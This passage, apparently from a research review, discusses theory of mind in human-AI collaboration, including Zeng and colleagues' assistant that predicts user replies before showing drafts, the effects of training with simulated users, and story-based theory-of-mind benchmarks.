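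A person's ratings also varied from question to question, and the AI's responses tended to be better when the person showed more theory of mind than usual. General experience with AI can't easily explain this, because that experience doesn't change between two questions. The pattern also remained after the researchers controlled for the length, readability and spelling of the prompts.

But the ratings came from the same prompts that produced the responses, so a well-written prompt could earn both a high rating and a good answer even if its writer never thought about what the AI knew. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge this and don't claim causation. Theory of mind is also hard to recognise in a prompt. When people rated a sample of 120 dialogues, the reliability of a single rater was only 0.13, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

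An earlier study, by Gero and colleagues in 2020, had a similar result. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, it found that people who had an accurate picture of their AI partner won a cooperative word game more often, while those who overestimated it tended to lose more often. Here too, some people may simply have been better both at the game and at judging the AI. Researchers could test whether understanding the AI helps people win by teaching a random half of the participants what it knows and comparing how often each half wins.

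Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people adapt to current models, but the models don't yet adapt to people. Their evidence is indirect. The gains depended mostly on the person's general ability to work with AI and on the question, and the researchers found no sign that particular people did unexpectedly well on particular questions. They would expect more such variation if both sides were adapting. The idea is worth testing with agents that act as well as talk, because a person who adapts well could compensate for an agent that has no model of its partner.

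### Why scores hardly moved

Several explanations could account for the small effects on performance, and they don't fit all the experiments equally well.

The tasks may have been too easy or too short. A partner model helps only if the agent would otherwise guess wrong and the mistake would hurt the team's performance. This explanation fits the tool-fetching game well, since one step could reveal which station the worker wanted. It also fits the pilot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), where everyone who worked with a language-model planner completed the task, in 5.2 trials on average. The theory-of-mind module ran only once every two trials, so it had time for just two updates. The cooking game was harder, but its cooks could still see much of what their partner was doing.

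The effort of communicating may explain why two-way messages lowered the cooking scores. It can't explain why the theory-of-mind module did not raise them, because the researchers compared the same people with and without the module under the same message rules. It also doesn't fit the tool-fetching game well, because the display there did not measurably increase workload and one group could leave it closed.

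The agents may also have had poor models of their partners, or been unable to act on good ones. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) separates these two problems in tests without people by giving language models the correct beliefs instead of having them infer their own. With correct beliefs, a model with 27 billion parameters completed 30 of 40 tasks, up from 22, but one with 4 billion completed only 8, up from 5. The smaller model evidently had other problems besides wrong beliefs. The strongest models completed 37 to 40 tasks, and correct beliefs did not consistently help them because they had little room to improve.

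The same tests show why better beliefs may not change what an agent does. In one task, the models had to choose which source to consult. The smallest model chose correctly 145 times, each time with at least one mistaken belief, because a choice may depend on only one belief being right. Similarly, an agent in a kitchen could correctly fry the beef while being wrong about why its partner wants it.

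Some benefits may not show up in a team's score. If a person works around an agent that misreads them, the burgers still get made, but the person has to do more of the thinking. In the tea-making study, the benefit of legible motion would not have shown up in a score based on total time. People don't always notice improvements either. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, found that the gains from training language models in theory of mind were often too subtle for users to perceive.

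The ease of the task seems to best explain the result in the tool-fetching game. The cooking results are harder to interpret, because either a weak module or a person who compensates for the agent would leave the score about the same. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking people to choose their next job privately and passing that choice to the agent in some of the games. If the score rose in those games, the module's inferences had been the problem. If it stayed the same, even an accurate model of the person's intentions would probably not help in that kitchen.

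## Language models trained to predict how a user will respond

The agent in the cooking experiment used an off-the-shelf language model to guess what its partner intended. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to anticipate its user's responses. Their assistant drafts a response, predicts what the user will say about it, and revises the draft before the user sees it. If the predictions are accurate, users read fewer flawed drafts and write fewer corrections.

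The assistant doesn't choose from a list of possible intentions, as PublicSelf does. It predicts the words of the user's next reply.

### Ask, draft or commit

At each turn, the assistant writes a hidden plan of two or three sentences and then picks one of three actions:

- *Ask* sends the user a clarifying question.
- *Draft* starts a hidden cycle of drafting, predicting and revising, which ends when the assistant shows the user a draft.
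- *Commit* submits the last draft the user saw as the final answer.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants a piece of writing with a section on Ultron, a Marvel villain. The request goes through these steps:

1. The assistant doesn't know what tone the user wants, so it chooses Ask. The user answers.
2. It chooses Draft and writes a first version, which stays hidden.
3. It writes the reply it expects, in the user's voice. This predicted reply complains that the Ultron section is weak.
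4. A fixed set of rules classifies the predicted reply as unsatisfied, so the assistant revises the draft with the predicted complaint in view.
5. It predicts the reply to the new version. This time the rules find no complaint, so it shows the draft.
6. The user accepts the draft, and the assistant can commit it.

A model without this procedure immediately answered the same request with a long draft, and the user had to read three drafts and write two corrections. The example is smoother than most, since users in the writing tests replied to the trained assistant 3.9 times on average.

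The assistant can revise a draft up to three times before showing it. The rules that trigger a revision are based only on wording. A question mark counts as dissatisfaction, as do phrases such as "wrong", "still" and "could you". In a test on replies to mathematics answers, the rules flagged 95.6% of the replies to wrong answers, but also 19.6% of the replies to right ones.

### Replies to drafts the user never saw

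To train the predictions, Zeng and colleagues need to know how the user would respond to every draft, including the discarded ones. For the draft the user sees, they have the actual reply. The user is another language model, Qwen3-32B, playing a person who wants help, so they can ask it after the conversation how it would have replied to each discarded draft. They call each of these answers a *counterfactual reply*. The assistant is a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-8B.

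Without counterfactual replies, the assistant would learn mostly from drafts it expected the user to accept. It would rarely find out whether the complaints it predicted, such as the one about Ultron, were realistic.

The *prediction loss* measures how badly the assistant predicts these replies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(t,k)\in S}\frac{1}{|\tilde u|}\,\log \pi_\theta(\tilde u \mid c)$$

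$S$ is the set of drafts, and $\tilde u$ is the user's reply to draft $k$ in turn $t$. $|\tilde u|$ is the reply's length in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. $\pi_\theta(\tilde u \mid c)$ is the probability that the assistant gives to that reply in the context $c$, which consists of the dialogue, the turn's drafts and the assistant's earlier predictions. If a reply has two tokens, to which the assistant gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 1.04. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.6, the loss falls to 0.37.

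The assistant also learns from a reward for the whole conversation:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - 0.01\left[0.5\,\frac{n}{N} + 0.1\min\!\left(1,\frac{\ell_u}{B_u}\right) + 0.4\min\!\left(1,\frac{\ell_a}{B_a}\right)\right]$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the task score, from 0 to 1. The bracket measures the user's effort by combining the number of user messages $n$, their length $\ell_u$, and the length of everything the assistant showed the user, $\ell_a$. $N$, $B_u$ and $B_a$ are fixed maximums. Hidden drafts don't count toward this effort because the user doesn't read them.

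The penalty never exceeds 0.01, but it can still affect training when conversations earn the same task score, because the training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares conversations with each other. The assistant attempts each task four times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four conversations solve a problem and earn 0.997, 0.996, 0.995 and 0.994 after the penalty. Their adjusted scores are then 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16, so the assistant learns to prefer the conversation that took the least effort. If one of the four had failed, the difference in task score would have far outweighed the penalty.

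The researchers train on the prediction loss and the reward together, but limit the prediction loss to half the reward's influence. Without this limit, the predictions could dominate, because they give the assistant feedback on every token, while the reward gives it one number per conversation.

### What prediction training added

Zeng and colleagues tested the assistant on competition mathematics, Python programming and document writing. They also trained versions without the prediction loss, without the effort penalty, and without either, all of which still drafted, predicted and revised. In "GRPO alone", the assistant was trained with the same reward but responded without these steps.

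| Version | Mathematics: problems solved | Coding: tests passed | Writing: overlap with a reference text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1% | 34.0% | 13.7 |
| GRPO alone | 74.1% | 48.9% | 17.9 |
| Full method | 79.6% | 51.1% | 19.1 |
| No prediction loss | 77.8% | 47.0% | 18.0 |
| No effort penalty | 82.2% | 54.4% | 19.2 |
| Neither | 77.2% | 48.1% | 18.1 |

The full method solved 5.5 percentage points more mathematics problems than GRPO alone. Most of that gain came from the drafting procedure, since the version without the prediction loss was 3.7 points ahead of GRPO. The prediction loss, which trains the model to predict the user, added the other 1.8 points. In coding, the prediction loss accounts for the whole gain.

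Judging by the published standard errors, the gains from the prediction loss range from less than one to about two times their uncertainty, and each score comes from a single training run. The consistency of the gains is better evidence, since the prediction loss raised the score in all three tasks, both with and without the effort penalty. If the loss had no effect, six independent comparisons would all favour it only one time in 64.

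The assistant's 79.6% score in mathematics is the share of problems it solved in up to four visible turns, with help from a simulated user who knew the right answer and could object to wrong ones. Most people who ask for a solution could not give that much help.

In a comparison of two versions of the new assistant trained with the same reward, the prediction loss reduced the number of user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, but hardly changed it in mathematics. Users had to do much less when the assistant was trained with GRPO alone, because it ended every writing conversation with its first draft. Zeng and colleagues regard this as a breakdown of collaboration. But the assistant's score was only 1.2 points lower on a measure of word overlap, and some users might well accept that to avoid writing four replies.

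The assistant did learn to predict its user's replies. GPT-4o-mini scored how closely the predictions matched the real replies on a scale from 0 to 100. The full method averaged between 42 and 47 across the three tasks, compared with 30 to 33 without the prediction loss. A score of 40 is a weak match and 60 a moderate one, so even the trained predictions often missed much of the reply. They may still be useful, because the assistant doesn't need the exact words of a complaint to see which part of a draft needs work.

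### When the assistant asked more questions

During training, the assistant stopped asking questions in mathematics and almost stopped in coding. In writing, where the opening request leaves out much more, a third of its decisions were still to ask a question. The researchers suspected that the assistant had settled too early on a few habits, so they added a bonus for varying its actions.

The assistant then asked more questions, and its scores fell in all three tasks. In mathematics, the share of its decisions that were questions rose from zero to 22%, and its score fell from 79.6% to 72.6%. The drops in coding (2.1 points) and writing (0.3) were within the margin of error.

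This is good evidence against asking more questions about a mathematics problem that is already complete, since each question uses up one of the four turns and the user may not reveal the answer. The result is weak evidence about questions in general, because the bonus rewarded variety instead of useful questions and also made the assistant commit more often in mathematics. The assistant makes no prediction before it asks, so it can't use its model of the user to judge whether a question is worthwhile. Zeng and colleagues suggest this as future work.

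### A user played by another language model

These experiments used only simulated users, which differ from people in ways that probably matter here. The researchers call a study with human users the most important next step.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 airline and retail tasks with 31 language models in the same role. The service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. The simulated customers tended to stay polite when something went wrong and to give all the details at once. 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

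Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether training an assistant with simulated users makes it more helpful to real ones. They trained one assistant with a language model instructed to play a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on what real users had written to chatbots. In a study of writing tasks with 283 people, the first assistant won only 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, while the second won 58%.

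Zeng and colleagues used a role-playing simulated user, so their gains may not carry over to people. This risk seems greatest for writing. Suh and colleagues tested simulated users on a benchmark built from real requests and found that the choice of simulated user mattered most for open-ended tasks such as creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

Learning to predict the user could make the problem worse, because the assistant learns the habits of one simulator. The coding simulator is instructed to reply "ok" when the code seems right, but a person might write "hm, fine" and mean that they have given up. The researchers also took the phrases in their satisfaction rules from the simulator's replies, so they would have to check these rules again with people.

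The tests also don't show whether people would wait. In the writing tasks, the assistant can generate up to 7,168 tokens of drafts and predictions before it shows one draft of at most 1,536 tokens. Delay doesn't affect a simulated user, which also answers every question.

Training with real people would raise another difficulty, because to collect counterfactual replies, the researchers would have to show people the flawed drafts that the method is supposed to spare them. They could instead train with a simulator based on real conversations and use people only for testing. An even easier check would be to pair the finished assistant with a different simulator. When Suh and colleagues did this, the assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 88.5 with that model but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned model scored 82.5 with the fine-tuned model.

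### Theory of mind learned from stories

Zeng and colleagues trained their assistant on the kind of conversation they tested it on. Gong and colleagues asked whether more general theory-of-mind techniques also help in conversation. They applied four techniques to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B:

- a prompt to *foresee and reflect*, which tells the model to anticipate the user's needs and next questions;
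- a prompt for *perspective-taking*, which tells it to consider what the user knows and wants before it answers;
- *supervised fine-tuning* on questions about stories in which characters have different information;
- *reinforcement learning* on similar stories, for Llama only.

The techniques raised scores on the story benchmark Hi-ToM by 2 to 5 percentage points. On ToMi, another story benchmark, reinforcement learning raised Llama's score from 61% to 81%.

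The researchers then tested the models in conversations. Some had a measurable goal, such as answering a physics question, writing code or editing a document, and others were for emotional support. The table gives each version's percentage of correct answers in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, its overall rating in simulated counselling, and the average rank people gave it, where lower is better.

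| Technique | GPT-4o: questions | GPT-4o: counselling | GPT-4o: rank | Llama: questions | Llama: counselling | Llama: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 7.37 | 2.53 | 71.4 | 7.37 | 3.09 |
| Foresee and reflect | 83.4 | 7.58 | 2.48 | 71.0 | 7.39 | 2.97 |
| Perspective-taking | 82.6 | 7.58 | 2.43 | 69.9 | 7.49 | 2.88 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.3 | 7.40 | 2.56 | 69.6 | 7.36 | 2.98 |
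| Reinforcement learning | – | – | – | 70.8 | 7.38 | 3.08 |

None of the techniques significantly improved performance on tasks with a measurable goal. Reinforcement learning had produced the largest gain on stories, but Llama answered slightly fewer questions correctly after this training. The coding and editing tests used only 100 tasks each, so they could have missed modest benefits.

On emotional support, both prompts significantly raised GPT-4o's counselling ratings, and perspective-taking raised Llama's. After reinforcement learning on stories, however, Llama's rating for ethical conduct fell from 5.85 to 5.50 in one set of conversations and from 5.92 to 5.52 in another.

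In the study with people, 100 participants discussed a problem such as a job crisis or poor sleep. Half saw versions of GPT-4o and half versions of Llama. In each of three rounds, they ranked the replies from all versions without knowing which was which. The techniques made no significant difference to the rankings ($p = 0.52$ for GPT-4o and $p = 0.94$ for Llama).

The study's design may have hidden some of the benefit. After each round, the top-ranked reply became part of the conversation for every version, so no version could build on its own earlier questions, and nobody talked to a single version from start to finish. Still, single replies didn't differ enough for people to agree on which were better. Some participants complained that the models "just jump into solutions" instead of asking questions first.

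Both models date from 2024. Newer models may already do what these two were prompted to do, which would leave less room for improvement, or they may make better use of what they infer. The results are therefore better evidence that story scores can mislead than that theory of mind is useless in conversation.

These results are also compatible with Zeng and colleagues'. Both groups used coding and writing tasks from CollabLLM, but only Zeng and colleagues trained their model on those tasks. Training with a simulated user seems to help with similar tasks, while training on stories doesn't carry over. Neither group tested people on tasks with a measurable goal.

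### Being the subject of someone's belief

Most story benchmarks are based on the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look for it, a model must distinguish what she believes from what is true. But her belief is about a marble rather than the model's own actions, the story contains everything the model needs to know, and the model's answer doesn't change what Sally thinks.

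Suppose a user writes "use the same format as last time" to an assistant that keeps no record of earlier conversations. The user falsely believes that the assistant remembers the format. Nobody states this belief or asks about it, so the assistant has to notice it. The assistant's reply will also affect the belief. If it invents a format, the user may become more convinced that it remembers.

Gong and colleagues adapted the training stories to conversation by replacing the main character's name with "I". In one story, the model has to say where "I" think Liam will look for a silver letter opener. Changing the pronoun doesn't make the model part of the situation, because Liam's belief is still about a letter opener.

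A language model may correctly predict what a partner will do but fail to act on that prediction. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, adapting to them. In its experiments, language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. LLAMA-2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted that move correctly 96.8% of the time but played about as well as if it had chosen at random. *DialToM* (2026) cites newer benchmarks that found a similar gap in frontier models.

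Zeng and colleagues' procedure narrows this gap because a predicted complaint automatically triggers a revision. That may be why the prediction loss improved the assistant's drafts. The story techniques, by contrast, did not specify what Gong and colleagues' models should do with an inference.

Researchers can also ask agents about their teammates' beliefs during a task. Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, had three GPT-4 agents search rooms and defuse bombs together. After an agent acted, they asked it whether a teammate knew the result of the action. They also asked second-order questions about what teammates believed the agent knew. These questions are closer to what a collaborator needs to work out, because the answers depend on what the agent has done and told the others.

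### Does predicting a reply model the user's interpretation?

A user's reply depends partly on how they interpret the assistant. Let $u$ be the reply, $d$ the draft and $h$ the dialogue so far. Let $m$ be the user's state of mind, including what they want and what they think the assistant knows. If the dialogue affects the reply only through $m$, then

$$P(u \mid d, h) = \sum_m P(u \mid d, m)\,P(m \mid h)$$

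An *explicit* model of the user estimates the terms on the right. PublicSelf and the card-sorting learner with its nested beliefs work this way, and *UserHarness* (2026) has language models reconstruct the user's observations, beliefs, goals and nested mental states before they answer. Zeng and colleagues train their assistant to estimate only the left side. It may form an *implicit* model of the user, representing something like $m$ because this helps it predict, but the training does not require it to.

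Riemer and colleagues argue that the difference has no practical importance as long as the predictions are right. This is often true. For example, if a user would misread an ambiguous sentence and object to it, an assistant that predicts the objection can rewrite the sentence and prevent the misunderstanding without representing it.

The argument fails when different interpretations lead to the same reply. Suppose an assistant shows a user some code and correctly predicts the reply "ok". One user may have checked the code, while another may wrongly believe the assistant has tested it. The assistant should tell the second user that the code is untested, but it has no reason to, because the predicted reply contains no complaint. Such mistaken beliefs can do the most harm, since users who don't know they are mistaken won't complain.

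Zeng and colleagues' simulated users also gave the assistant little reason to learn about such beliefs. They were told to compare each draft with private requirements or a correct answer and report a problem, so their replies depended mainly on what they wanted and hardly at all on what they thought of the assistant. To predict such replies, the assistant needs a first-order inference about the user's requirements. Zeng and colleagues' method could capture how users interpret an assistant when this affects what they say, but these experiments mostly don't test that.

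Before each reply in the coding and writing tasks, the simulated user writes a short summary of what the assistant has learned so far. The summary records the user's belief about the assistant, but the assistant receives only the reply. If the assistant also had to predict the summary, it would practise second-order inference, which here means inferring what the user thinks it knows. The researchers already have some of the data they would need for this.

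Other simulators also model the user's state of mind. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a simulator to generate a user's beliefs, goals, emotions, values and stance as well as their response. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a simulator that privately evaluates the assistant's last message before writing the next user turn. These evaluations are meant to match those of real people. An assistant that learned to predict them could detect dissatisfaction that users don't express.

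But simulated users' views of an assistant need to be checked against those of real people. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) generated 23,400 conversations between simulated users and assistants. About 34% of the users' messages treated the assistant as having a mind, for instance by asking what it thought. Giving the simulated user an anxious need for closeness raised this share by 2 percentage points when one language model played the user and by 24 when another did. An assistant trained on one simulator's view of it could therefore learn a view that few people hold.

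Researchers could test whether a reply predictor models the user's interpretation by giving it the same request and the same draft, which ignores an attached file, in two conversations. In one, the user has shown that they think the assistant can open the file, and in the other, they know it can't. A predictor that models the user's view should predict different replies. A harder test is whether the assistant corrects the user when the predicted reply is simply "thanks".
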